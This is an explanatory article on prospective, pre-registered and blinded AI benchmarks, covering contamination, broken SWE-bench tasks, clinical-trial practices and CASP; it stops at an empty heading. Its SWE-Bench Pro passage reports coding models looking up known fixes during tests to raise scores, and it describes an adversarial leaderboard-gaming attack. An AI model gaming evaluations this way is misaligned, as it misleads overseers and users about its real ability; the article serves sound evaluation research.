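# Pre-registered, blinded prospective benchmarks for AI systems

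## Benchmarks, contamination and the idea of a prospective test

In a prospective benchmark, the organisers collect the tasks and fix the rules before anyone runs an artificial intelligence (AI) system on those tasks. Stricter versions also require the organisers to deposit a dated, unalterable plan of the test and its analysis with a third party before results exist (pre-registration), and to keep the tasks and answers from the system's developers until the run (task blinding). Medical researchers developed most of these practices for clinical trials. AI developers often use a weaker test and report scores on question sets that anyone can download.

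### Why people trust a score

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where a groove cut into a surface gave a levelling rod a fixed reference point. In AI, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to measure and compare systems. Each task pairs an input, such as an exam question or a bug report, with a way to tell success from failure. The score is usually the share of tasks passed.

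Readers of a benchmark score usually want to predict how the model will do on other tasks. A firm that sees a model fix 80% of 500 software bugs wants to know how many of its own bugs the model would fix. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumption that justifies such a prediction. In classical machine learning, researchers draw training and test examples independently from one distribution and fit the model on the training examples alone. If the model would succeed on a fraction p of all tasks in that distribution, its expected score on the test sample is also p, so the score estimates performance on new tasks from the same distribution.

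Prior exposure to test tasks inflates the estimate of the true pass rate p. If the system has already seen a fraction c of the tasks and passes those at a higher rate q, its expected score is (1 − c)p + cq, which exceeds p by c(q − p). For example, a system with a true rate of 50% that has seen a quarter of the tasks and passes 95% of those would be expected to score about 61%, and a reader could not tell from the score alone that it was inflated.

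Sculley and colleagues think the old assumption cannot be made to hold for generative models. The training text is so vast that nobody can say with confidence what lies outside it, and users want good performance on novel tasks, not on more examples like the training data. They propose treating a test as leaked once anyone has posted it online or sent it over a network to a model. They accept that this rule would end the practice of rerunning a published test to check a result. They wrote the paper at Kaggle, which hosts AI competitions, so they have a stake in the alternative they recommend.

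### How contamination gets in

Contamination is any exposure of a system or its developers to test tasks or answers, before or during the test, that raises the score without raising the ability being measured. Some researchers use the word only for exposure during training. The broader definition is more useful now that systems search the web while they work.

The plainest case of contamination is test items in the training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect by training one copy of a small open model on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. The clean copy averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks and the contaminated one 53.3%. A copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples reached 61.2%, so a few thousand leaked items produced more than half the gain that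 a far larger clean training set did.

Developers filter copies of test problems out of their training data, mostly by matching strings of text, which misses paraphrases and near copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the Olmo 3 model for items that restate a test problem or supply the idea that solves it. They found at least one such item for 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches they had confirmed.

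They then measured the effect of training on such items. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, training on restated versions of half the problems raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, both on that half and on the held-out half. At a realistic rate of 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on the held-out problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, but it was already near chance, which makes that benchmark a weak control. The researchers also found no MuSR duplicates in the part of the Olmo data that they searched. The experiment therefore shows that duplicates at this rate can raise MuSR scores, but not how much they have inflated any published score.

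An AI system that can search the web may find benchmark answers during the test, even if it never saw them in training. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked a web-searching system on six medical benchmarks and recorded when it reached a page containing both the question and the answer. It did so for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation sites have copied widely, and for about 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. They estimated that this inflated scores by no more than 4%.

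In coding the effect can be much larger. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks taken from the history of real software projects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at maximum effort, looked up the known fix for 63% of the tasks it solved, either on the web or in later project history bundled with the task. Jain then changed the harness, the software that gives a model tasks, tools and repeated calls, to remove the history and block most of the network. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, so the model could evidently solve about three quarters of the looked-up tasks without help. Jain works at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, whose own model had the largest fall in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

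US government evaluators found far less of this. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 0.1% of the logs for another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, they found that the model had succeeded by looking up a solution, a figure they call a lower bound. Part of the gap may be due to the age of the models, since the earlier Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in the sealed harness in Jain's runs.

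Finally, developers who know the test items can adjust prompts and settings until the score rises, or build many versions and publish the best. Selecting the best score inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose ten versions would each pass half of all tasks, and each takes a 100-task test, with chance affecting each score independently. The standard error of each score is 5 points, and the best of the ten will on average be almost 8 points too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this practice at Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, where a few large companies could test many versions privately and submit only the one they preferred. In the paper's simulations, testing ten versions added about 100 points to the best rating.

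It is less clear how much damage repeated reuse does by itself. Sculley and colleagues cite earlier work on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. In that work, models ranked in nearly the same order on new images as before, which Sculley and colleagues admit surprised them.

### GPT-4 before and after September 2021

The best-known evidence of contamination comes from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. Every problem on the site is dated, and the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 ended in September 2021. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. The gap is too wide to be luck, even with so few problems. The exact 95% binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval is 69% to 100% for the old problems and 0% to 31% for the new ones. Narayanan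 and Kapoor (2023) reported in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before September 5, 2021, but none from after September 12.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, repeated the comparison on nearly 5,000 problems. On the easiest group, GPT-4's success rate fell from 81.4% before the cutoff to 11.7% after it. On the medium group it fell from 43.7% to zero.

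Huang and colleagues grouped problems by Codeforces' difficulty rating, which is based on how human contestants performed. This answers much of the objection that contest problems became harder or changed in style. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) ran a sharper test in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They counted how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub, the main public store of program code, and checked whether that count predicted success. For problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the count was associated with 4.5% higher odds that GPT-4's program passed a test case. For later problems there was no detectable association (odds ratio 1.000, 95% interval 0.986 to 1.014). The association appeared only where public copies could have entered the training data. Rising difficulty alone would not produce that pattern, although Roberts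 and colleagues concede that some unmeasured factor might.

*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found the same pattern in GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4. GPT-4o scored 52.0% on Java tasks from before its training cutoff and 32.8% on those from after it.

### SWE-bench: contaminated tasks and broken tasks

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, until then a standard measure of coding ability. The benchmark has 500 tasks from public Python projects. In each task, the model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check the model's change. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for OpenAI's decision, which are easy to confuse.

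One was broken tasks. OpenAI's reviewers audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. Often the hidden tests required a detail missing from the bug report, such as a particular name for a new function, so correct repairs failed. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks for their difficulty, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the roughly 82 faulty tasks are at least 16% of its 500.

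The other was contamination. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about individual tasks. Each of the three reproduced original repairs or wording from bug reports for some tasks. This shows that the models had been exposed to those tasks, but not how many points the exposure added to their scores.

Broken tests usually lower a benchmark score and contamination raises it, but on SWE-bench Verified the two also interacted, because a test that is nearly impossible to pass honestly rewards a system that has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task never specified, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced the parameter.

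OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead after finding milder contamination there. It withdrew the recommendation less than five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to July 8, 2026. By then, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI gave broken tasks as its only reason for the withdrawal. An agent-assisted review judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken.

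A model that passed every sound task and no others would score between 66% and 73%, so the top score of 80.3% must include passes on broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair. On the others, a model could have guessed well or looked up the answer, and the July post does not separate the two. Evidence of lookup comes from Jain's audit and from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, which reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from project histories.

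*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) sets three conditions for a passing score to be meaningful: the tasks resemble the intended work, the solution does not depend on exposure before or during the task, and the test rejects wrong answers. New and secret tasks help only with the second condition, because keeping a faulty test secret does not correct its faults.

### What clinical trials contribute

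All the evidence so far is retrospective. Researchers ran systems on existing tasks whose answers were already in circulation, or examined old runs. Even the Codeforces studies collected years of old problems and then looked for a break in the results. A prospective test runs systems before the answers are in circulation, an approach that organisers in protein structure prediction have used for decades.

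Medicine has the most developed rules for working in that order. Before a trial begins, its investigators write a protocol that sets the number of patients, who may join, the main outcome and how missing data will be handled. Many also register the trial publicly. In *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017) applied these rules to benchmark studies of statistical methods, treating datasets as the patients and methods as the therapies. Most of the comparisons they examined, which tested ways of classifying gene-expression data, used between 2 and 11 datasets, but they calculated that detecting a 3-point difference in error rates could take 43 datasets.

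They worry most about researchers excluding datasets after seeing the results. An honest researcher may see a method fail on one dataset, notice something unusual about that dataset, and drop it for what seems like a good reason. Clinical trials guard against this with intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every enrolled patient in the group to which they were randomly assigned. A benchmark would similarly count every dataset and score crashed runs by a rule set beforehand, such as giving them the same score as the worst competitor.

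Blinding carries over less directly from clinical trials to AI benchmarks. In a trial, it keeps patients, carers or assessors from knowing who received which treatment. Grader blinding, which hides from graders which system produced an answer, derives directly from this practice. Boulesteix and colleagues also suggest labelling the methods A, B and C during debugging, so that nobody looks harder for errors in the method they favour. Task blinding, which keeps a system from being trained on the test tasks, has no close medical counterpart because drugs are not trained.

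They also ask for neutral authors, who prefer none of the methods and are about equally skilled in all of them, but admit that few teams qualify. AI tests can instead use an independent coordinator, a person or body with no stake in the systems, to hold the tasks and enforce the protocol.

Neither field has a way to draw a fair sample of test problems. Researchers can recruit patients for a trial from a population, but nobody has a list of all datasets, or of all coding problems, to sample from. Boulesteix and colleagues conclude that a benchmark result holds for its source of data and is not a proper inference about a wider population. The same limit applies to a test kept perfectly secret.

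### Four properties that people run together

"Held-out", "fresh", "blind" and "pre-registered" describe four separate properties of an AI test, and a test can have any one of them without the others. Descriptions of tests often use these words as if each implied the rest.

| Property | What it requires | How a test can have it and still be weak |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | The tasks and answers did not exist in public when the system's training ended | The developer downloads last month's contest problems and adjusts the prompts between runs |
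| Hidden tasks | The developers cannot see tasks or answers until the run | A company compiles a private set from old public bug repairs |
| Locked protocol | Tasks, scoring, exclusions and analysis stay fixed, or change only with disclosure | A team registers a careful analysis plan for a benchmark that has been online since 2023 |
| Frozen system | Model, prompts, code and settings stay fixed | The frozen model's training data already contained the questions |

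The protocol lock is the moment from which the rules stay fixed, and the system freeze is the corresponding moment for the tested system. The lock and the freeze each prevent a different way of improving a score after the fact. Organisers can keep a locked plan private and publish only a hash commitment, a short fingerprint of the file that others can later use to check that nobody altered it.

A frozen system with web access can still find tasks published after the freeze, so the tasks have to stay private until the run ends, or the harness has to block network access.

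## What a locked protocol prevents and what it leaves open

A protocol lock protects only the decisions that the protocol contains. If the plan gives a scoring rule but says nothing about crashed runs, someone will have to decide how to count the crashes after seeing which tasks they hit. For a test that reports a pass rate, the organisers need to settle twelve things beforehand:

- for the tasks, which ones are eligible, how many there will be, and what grounds justify excluding one
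- for the system, the exact version, the prompts, the tools, the budget of time or money, and the number of attempts
- for the scoring, what counts as a pass, and how to treat crashes and missing answers
- for the analysis, when the test stops, and which calculation gives the headline result

Omitting a few tasks can change a score substantially, and there are reasonable arguments both for counting such tasks and for leaving them out. Suppose a system passes 20 of 40 tasks, fails 16 and crashes on 4. It scores 50% if the crashes count as failures, 56% if the organisers drop them, and 59% if they also drop two failed tasks as ambiguous.

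The stopping rule can matter even more. A system with a true pass rate of 50% has a 13% chance of scoring 60% or more on 40 tasks. An evaluator who checks the running pass rate after every ten tasks, and stops as soon as it reaches 60%, has a 46% chance of reporting such a score.

Prompts are the hardest item to lock early, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), tells evaluators to score every model's answers the same way. It lets them refine the prompts for each model when measuring the most it can do, as long as they record every change, the reason for it and its effect. In a prospective test, they would have to refine the prompts on other tasks before the system freeze.

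### Two written models

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a general six-phase template meant mainly for small and medium-sized teams. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation, write a project plan and deposit all of this in a time-stamped repository before they collect data, analyse it and draw conclusions. They then file a final report alongside the registration and explain every deviation from the plan.

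This lock is soft because evaluators may go back to an earlier phase, change the procedure after a pilot, or keep the registration private, provided they document what they did. Carro and colleagues also worry about people who "pre-register" a study they have already run. They propose getting outside feedback on the plan, because a finished study is hard to pass off as a future one if a reviewer can demand even a minor change. Five of their six worked examples apply the template to existing studies, and the sixth is hypothetical. The examples show how to fill in the template, but not whether using it changes the results people report.

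The Discovery Certification Protocol is much stricter and has a narrower purpose. Ning, Zhong and colleagues designed it to test claims that an AI research agent found something through its own experiments (*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, 2026). For example, an agent might run dozens of experiments and produce a well-tuned database, even though a similar agent could have produced an equally good one from the starting information alone.

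The auditors first register the task, model, tools, budgets, baseline, validity rules, stopping procedure and statistical analysis. The agent then commits to a final output before anyone reveals the hidden score. Fresh agents with the same model, budget and starting information try to match that score without seeing the first agent's experiments. A single valid match defeats the claim. In each of the two main audits on real data, all 96 fresh attempts fell short, so with 99% confidence, the chance of a match is at most 4.7% per attempt.

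Two of the rules account for failures that might otherwise go unrecorded. Every attempt that starts stays in the ledger, including timeouts, invalid outputs and infrastructure faults. Every audit that starts, even if nobody finishes it, uses up part of an error budget, which is the total risk of a false pass that the auditors agreed to accept. Without the second rule, a team could keep running audits until one passed. If each audit has a 5% chance of a false pass, a team that runs 14 and publishes only the successes has a 51% chance of publishing at least one false pass. If the team has to divide the 5% among the 14 audits in advance, the total risk stays at or below 5%.

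Ning and colleagues did not foresee every problem themselves. In an audit that used a dataset of bean images, an agent left an extra file in a reserved directory, which made the audit incomplete under the original rules. After scoring, the researchers changed the rule so that such a file no longer mattered, and the audit passed. They report both verdicts and label the second exploratory. In a database audit, they corrected a checking program that had misapplied a registered rule, and the verdict changed from inconclusive to a pass. In a third audit, they changed how a timeout counted, which did not affect the verdict.

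Both changes that altered a verdict turned it into a pass. Both may well be justified, since the stray file held just a public identifier, but readers can judge that only because the original rules and verdicts are on record. The researchers also ran and judged all the audits themselves. They issued no formal certificates, which would require review by an independent authority.

### Which safeguard stops which leak

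Each safeguard closes a particular route by which a score can rise without any rise in ability.

| Leak | What happens | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Training leakage | The training data contain the tasks, their answers or close copies | New tasks, or tasks that the organisers have kept secret |
| Lookup | The system finds answers during the run | Secrecy until the run ends, or a harness without network access |
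| Tuning to the tasks | Developers adjust prompts, tools or code after seeing tasks or scores | A system freeze before the developers see either |
| Choices after results | Organisers pick the most flattering run, scoring rule, subset of tasks or stopping point | A protocol lock |
| Unreported tests | A team runs several tests and publishes the one that went well | A public count of every test that starts |
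| Partial grading | Graders favour a system whose answers they recognise | Grader blinding |
| Faulty tasks | The scoring rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones | Review of the tasks and scoring before the lock |

New tasks prevent training leakage because no model could have been trained on text that did not yet exist. This protection is weaker if a new task restates an old one. Spiesberger and colleagues found that many published test problems do this. Secret tasks have the same weakness, and organisers also have to trust everyone who has handled them.

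Researchers depend on the provider to freeze a commercial model. Ning and colleagues used one model whose provider gave no version number for the weights, so they could only record the model's name, the address they called and the dates. If a provider replaces a model without changing its name, outsiders may not notice.

Locking a protocol before the models to be tested exist can limit selective reporting, even when the tasks are old. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses researchers who try many models and settings and then report the combination that gives the result they want. Its team first ran 14 existing models in 11 configurations each, for a total of 154 combinations on each of two tasks. On March 25, 2026, they registered a protocol for models that did not yet exist. Only mid-tier conversational models from four named companies would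 count, and they had to be released after the registration and listed on a particular website. Six models later qualified, and the team used one as the main test and the other five to check whether the result persisted.

Nobody could have chosen a setting based on its results on those six models, because those results did not exist yet. But this order of events does not protect against training leakage. If the tasks in such a study are public, developers have extra time to train on them.

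### Reporting the best of five runs

Locking the protocol matters most when there are few tasks, because chance can then change scores substantially. If a system has an independent 50% chance of passing each of 40 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points.

Suppose the team runs the test five times and reports the best score. The largest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.16 standard errors above the mean, so the expected inflation is 1.16 × 7.9, or about 9 points. The team will on average report 59% for a system whose true rate is 50%. The chance of reaching 60% rises from 13% with a single run to 51% with the best of five. With 400 tasks, the expected inflation would be about 3 points.

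The remedy is to decide beforehand which number to report, such as the first run's score or the average of all five. Both have an expected score of 50%.

A system can also legitimately make five attempts, if it picks its final answer without seeing the hidden scores. Ning and colleagues count a best-of-five procedure as one episode with five candidates. The extra attempts then count toward the system's stated budget, and the comparison is fair only if the other systems get the same budget.

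The nine-point figure assumes that the five runs are fully independent. Repeated runs of one system on the same tasks are usually correlated, because the system always passes some tasks and always fails others. Suppose it always passes 10 of the 40 tasks, always fails 10, and has an even chance on the remaining 20. Its average is still 50%, but only the 20 uncertain tasks vary between runs, so the standard deviation between runs falls to 5.6 points and the expected inflation to 6.5. With only 8 uncertain tasks, the inflation is about 4 points, and with none it is zero. In general, a correlation of ρ between the runs multiplies the inflation by √(1 − ρ).

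Choosing among scoring rules usually inflates the score less, for the same reason. Five rules applied to the same 40 answers will agree on most of them. If they disagree on only 4 answers, and each rule accepts or rejects those as if by a coin toss, picking the most favourable rule adds a little under 3 points on average. But if one rule is consistently more lenient, picking it adds the full difference in scores every time, and adding tasks does not shrink the gain.

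Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found this kind of correlation between ImageNet models, whose predictions agreed far more than their accuracy alone would imply. They proved that such similarity limits how much reusing a test set can mislead.

### What a lock cannot repair

If the organisers of the 40-task test register a single run, they remove all 9 points of inflation from selection but none of the inflation from training leakage. The system in the earlier example, which had a true rate of 50% but had already seen a quarter of the tasks, would still score about 61% on average, even if the organisers forbade exclusions, fixed the scoring code and published a hash commitment for every file. Those rules constrain what people do after the lock, and the training happened before it. Even an exact confidence interval would centre on a figure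 about 11 points too high.

Registration also does not constrain other choices made before the protocol is locked. An organiser could try out 100 candidate tasks on a favoured system, keep the 40 that suit it, and then register a flawless protocol. Having an independent coordinator select the tasks protects against this better than any registration.

Locking a protocol can also preserve its mistakes. If the scoring code rejects correct answers, as it did for many SWE-bench tasks, organisers who follow their plan will publish a wrong score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, therefore tells evaluators to verify the items, the scoring code and the metrics before the run. It also tells them to record how they expect the system to score against a baseline, which makes it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result.

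### How honest researchers end up with flattering results

Researchers can produce unreliable results without acting in bad faith. In *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) blame the field's unreliable results on a general lack of awareness and pressure to publish positive findings. They do not think deliberate actions are the cause.

Most comparisons of methods appear in papers that introduce a new method, and their authors usually know that method much better than its competitors. They tend to tune it better and debug it more thoroughly. Boulesteix and colleagues wanted to prevent this uneven debugging by hiding the methods' names, because it biases the comparison even when every bug fixed is real.

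Herrmann and colleagues also cite a neutral comparison of methods for predicting survival times. Almost any method, even a simple baseline, could take almost any rank depending on the choice of datasets, the performance measure and the way of combining results. A researcher who makes these choices one at a time, with the results in view, can easily settle on a favourable combination without planning to.

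### The case for "anything goes"

Machine learning made great progress without most of these safeguards. Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has made this case most fully. His group's page, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the field's method as "anything goes", meaning that researchers experiment as they please and only the benchmark keeps them in check. In an essay for the institute, Hardt notes that machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, although statisticians had prescribed locking them in a vault. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images. According to the textbook argument, reusing a test set that much should have made the scores worthless.

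Where researchers have checked for damage from test-set reuse, they have found little. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested models on new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, built by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the models kept almost exactly the same order. The paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images rather than to reuse. Reuse should have hurt the newest models most, since their developers had the longest time to adapt to the old test sets, but those models lost the least accuracy. Locking the protocol would not have prevented a drop caused by harder images.

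Hardt's group built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

The evidence extends beyond images. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred Kaggle contests. Contestants could test their models repeatedly against a public ranking, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the winners. Comparing the two rankings shows how far contestants had overfitted to the public one. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, summarize the result as little evidence of severe overfitting.

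Work by Avrim Blum and Hardt may explain why reuse did so little harm. They proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. This hides small chance gains, so developers cannot build on them. The required size of the test set then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it would if nobody adapted to earlier scores. Blum and Hardt argue that researchers who respond mainly to convincing improvements behave as if they were using such a leaderboard. If they are right, ordinary scientific habits already provide some of the protection that a formal lock is meant to give.

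### Why the record may not carry over

The main reason for doubt, which Hardt himself gives, is that the ImageNet results compare models trained on the same data, whereas today's models train on huge collections of web text and outsiders do not know what data each one was trained on. A worse model may score higher because its training data prepared it better for the test. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) also argues that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Hardt proposes giving every model the same additional training on the task before comparing them. This requires access to the models and suitable training data, and it measures how good a model becomes with equal preparation rather than how good the released model is.

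This reply is a good argument for new or secret tasks but not for pre-registration, because locking a protocol doesn't change what a model was trained on. The argument for locking has to be based on other differences between the old benchmarks and the new tests.

One difference is the size of the test set. The reassuring studies mostly concern test sets large enough for chance to matter little, so they are much weaker evidence about a test with a few dozen tasks. Hardt mentions MMLU, a language-model benchmark with 14,042 questions. If a model's true success rate is 50%, reporting the best of five independent runs would add about half a percentage point to its score on MMLU and about 9 points on a 40-task test.

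It also matters whether a test is meant to rank systems or measure a rate. The ranking of models held up on ImageNet, but Hardt stresses that scores do not carry over even between similar datasets, and he regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. Many small prospective tests instead measure a rate, such as how many of 40 research problems a system can solve. If only one system is tested, there is no ranking to use instead.

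Modern benchmarks also report many numbers at once. Allouah and Duchi show that the Ladder's protection weakens as the number of criteria grows, because a model that is not the best overall can still set a record under some weighting of the criteria, and each record reveals something about the hidden test set. For a fixed number of criteria, the necessary test-set size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions. For a million submissions, ignoring constants, the necessary size is about 14 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

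Allouah and Duchi tested the idea by attacking four language-model benchmarks. Their program submitted thousands of random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, then used the feedback to choose which rules to combine. When the leaderboard showed only new overall records, the final system came first on the reused test questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials on average. The figure rose to 95% when the leaderboard also showed task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all counts. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than an honest team would make. They leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

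### Does a fixed plan suppress exploration?

A separate worry is that registration makes research rigid. Much of the progress Hardt describes came from people trying things and keeping what worked. Few could have written down in advance what they were going to try, and requiring a plan for every experiment would probably have slowed the field.

Carro and colleagues call this objection unfounded. In their view, a registration only shows which decisions researchers made beforehand and which came later, without restricting what they do. Deviations are acceptable if the researchers can explain them. That answers the worry about freedom, but the more freely a team may deviate, the less its registration prevents and the more readers have to judge each explanation for themselves. Carro and colleagues accept that their template suits some work badly, including purely exploratory analysis and evaluations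 on very short timelines. It also takes more effort than writing everything up at the end.

Herrmann and colleagues think most empirical work in machine learning is exploratory, and that researchers should label it that way instead of presenting it as a test of a claim. On that view, a researcher who tries 50 settings and reports the best result has done nothing wrong, as long as nobody reads that score as an estimate of performance on new tasks.

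The Kaggle contests combined both approaches. For months, contestants could try whatever they liked against the public ranking. The organisers then decided the result on data that they had used for nothing else. The contests are among the best evidence that free experimentation does little harm, yet they ended with the kind of test the statisticians had prescribed. A prospective benchmark can similarly hold the people who run the test to a locked protocol while leaving developers free to experiment on other tasks until the system freeze.

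## CASP: blind prediction of protein structures

Biologists have run CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a blind prospective test of computer methods, every two years since 1994. Participants predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins before anyone publishes the measured structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular structure. Laboratories can easily read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, but measuring the structure is slow and sometimes fails.

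Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, trace CASP to the early 1990s, when several groups reported rapid progress but their methods did poorly in practical use. Some of the successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structure. Even careful researchers who test on published structures risk biasing their predictions toward the known answer, according to *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others therefore organised a blind test. In the first round, predictions for proteins without known relatives were essentially random.

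### How a round works

Each round relies on laboratories that have solved a structure, or soon expect to, and have not released it. CASP's *Questions and Answers* lets them offer it as a target through a web form, by email, or by ticking a box in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures. For the 2026 round, CASP required laboratories to keep their data out of papers, preprints, conference material and the archive until the prediction season ended. In 2018, it asked only that they give at least three weeks' notice before a release. Like First Proof, a recent blinded test on unpublished mathematics problems, CASP depends on people keeping answers secret until the deadline.

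The organisers post the sequences on working days, at most three a day. Automatic servers must return their predictions, called models, within 72 hours, and CASP's *Registration Instructions* forbid human intervention in those entries. Human teams usually get two weeks and may combine expertise and software as they like. A team may submit up to five models per target.

After the deadlines, independent assessors, who know the entrants only by group number, compare the models with the measured structures. Assessors may not compete in the area they judge, and participants may not contact them. People may normally join only one human team and one server team, which limits the kind of selective submission seen at Chatbot Arena. The organisers allow several entries from one laboratory if the methods differ.

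CASP lacks two of the safeguards described earlier. Human teams don't have to freeze their systems, and they see each task as soon as the organisers post it, with only the answer kept secret. A result can therefore measure a team and its software together. In the 2024 round, for example, a team called MULTICOM knew that viral tail proteins are usually straight, although the standard software tended to bend them. It modelled one such protein in three overlapping segments and joined them into a straight whole.

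The protocol is also only partly locked. Assessors start from the criteria of earlier rounds but may add measures they consider appropriate. Where possible, the organisers also apply the old criteria so that readers can see how changing the criteria affects the results.

### The main score

The main score for a single protein is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one so that they match as closely as possible, then compares the position of one particular carbon atom in each amino acid. It calculates the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions, does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and averages the four percentages. For example, percentages of 60, 80, 90 and 98 give a score of 82.

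On a rough scale given by Lupas and colleagues, a score around 20 means the model is largely random, and a score around 50 means the overall arrangement of the chain is right. Above 80, more of the details are right, and above 95, the model is as accurate as one built from experimental data. A stricter version of the score, GDT_HA, halves all four distances.

### Comparing teams on a few dozen targets

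Laboratories supplied about 1,300 targets for the first sixteen rounds, or roughly 80 per round. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports 101 targets for the 2024 round, CASP16, although CASP's website puts the number above 150. Each ranking is based on fewer targets because CASP ranks each category separately. The main categories in CASP16 had about 40 targets each.

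Forty targets can compare teams more reliably than they can measure any one team's success rate, because every team predicts the same proteins. In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked the entries for single proteins by z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a model scores above or below the average for its target. They added up the z-scores over all targets and counted a missing answer as −2, the same as a very bad one, so that a team could not climb the ranking by skipping hard proteins. The 42 proteins in the main phase had 74 separately scored parts, which the assessors weighted so that each protein counted equally.

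For each pair of leading teams, they checked whether the lead could be luck by drawing a new random set, with repeats allowed, from the targets both teams had attempted and recomputing the winner. They did this 1,000 times per pair. A lead that depends on two or three proteins disappears in many of the draws. Three entries from the Yang lab came out significantly ahead of the rest across all phases. The method treats the targets as independent, but two of the proteins had similar structures.

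The assessors also made some choices after seeing the results. They tried two ways of treating poor z-scores and preferred the one that separated the teams better. They combined nine measures of accuracy, weighting them partly by precedent and partly by judgment. Dropping any one measure barely changed the ranking. Giving more weight to MolProbity, a measure of physical plausibility, would have changed the ranking considerably, but they kept that weight low, as in the previous round.

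The main ranking used the best of each team's five models, which can be identified only once the experimental structure is known. Every team had five attempts, so the comparison is fair, but the scores are higher than a user would get by relying on a team's first choice. Many of the leading teams put their best model first only slightly more often than the 20% expected by chance. When the assessors ranked first choices alone, the public server for Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 rose to second place and was not significantly worse than the winner.

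### Group 427

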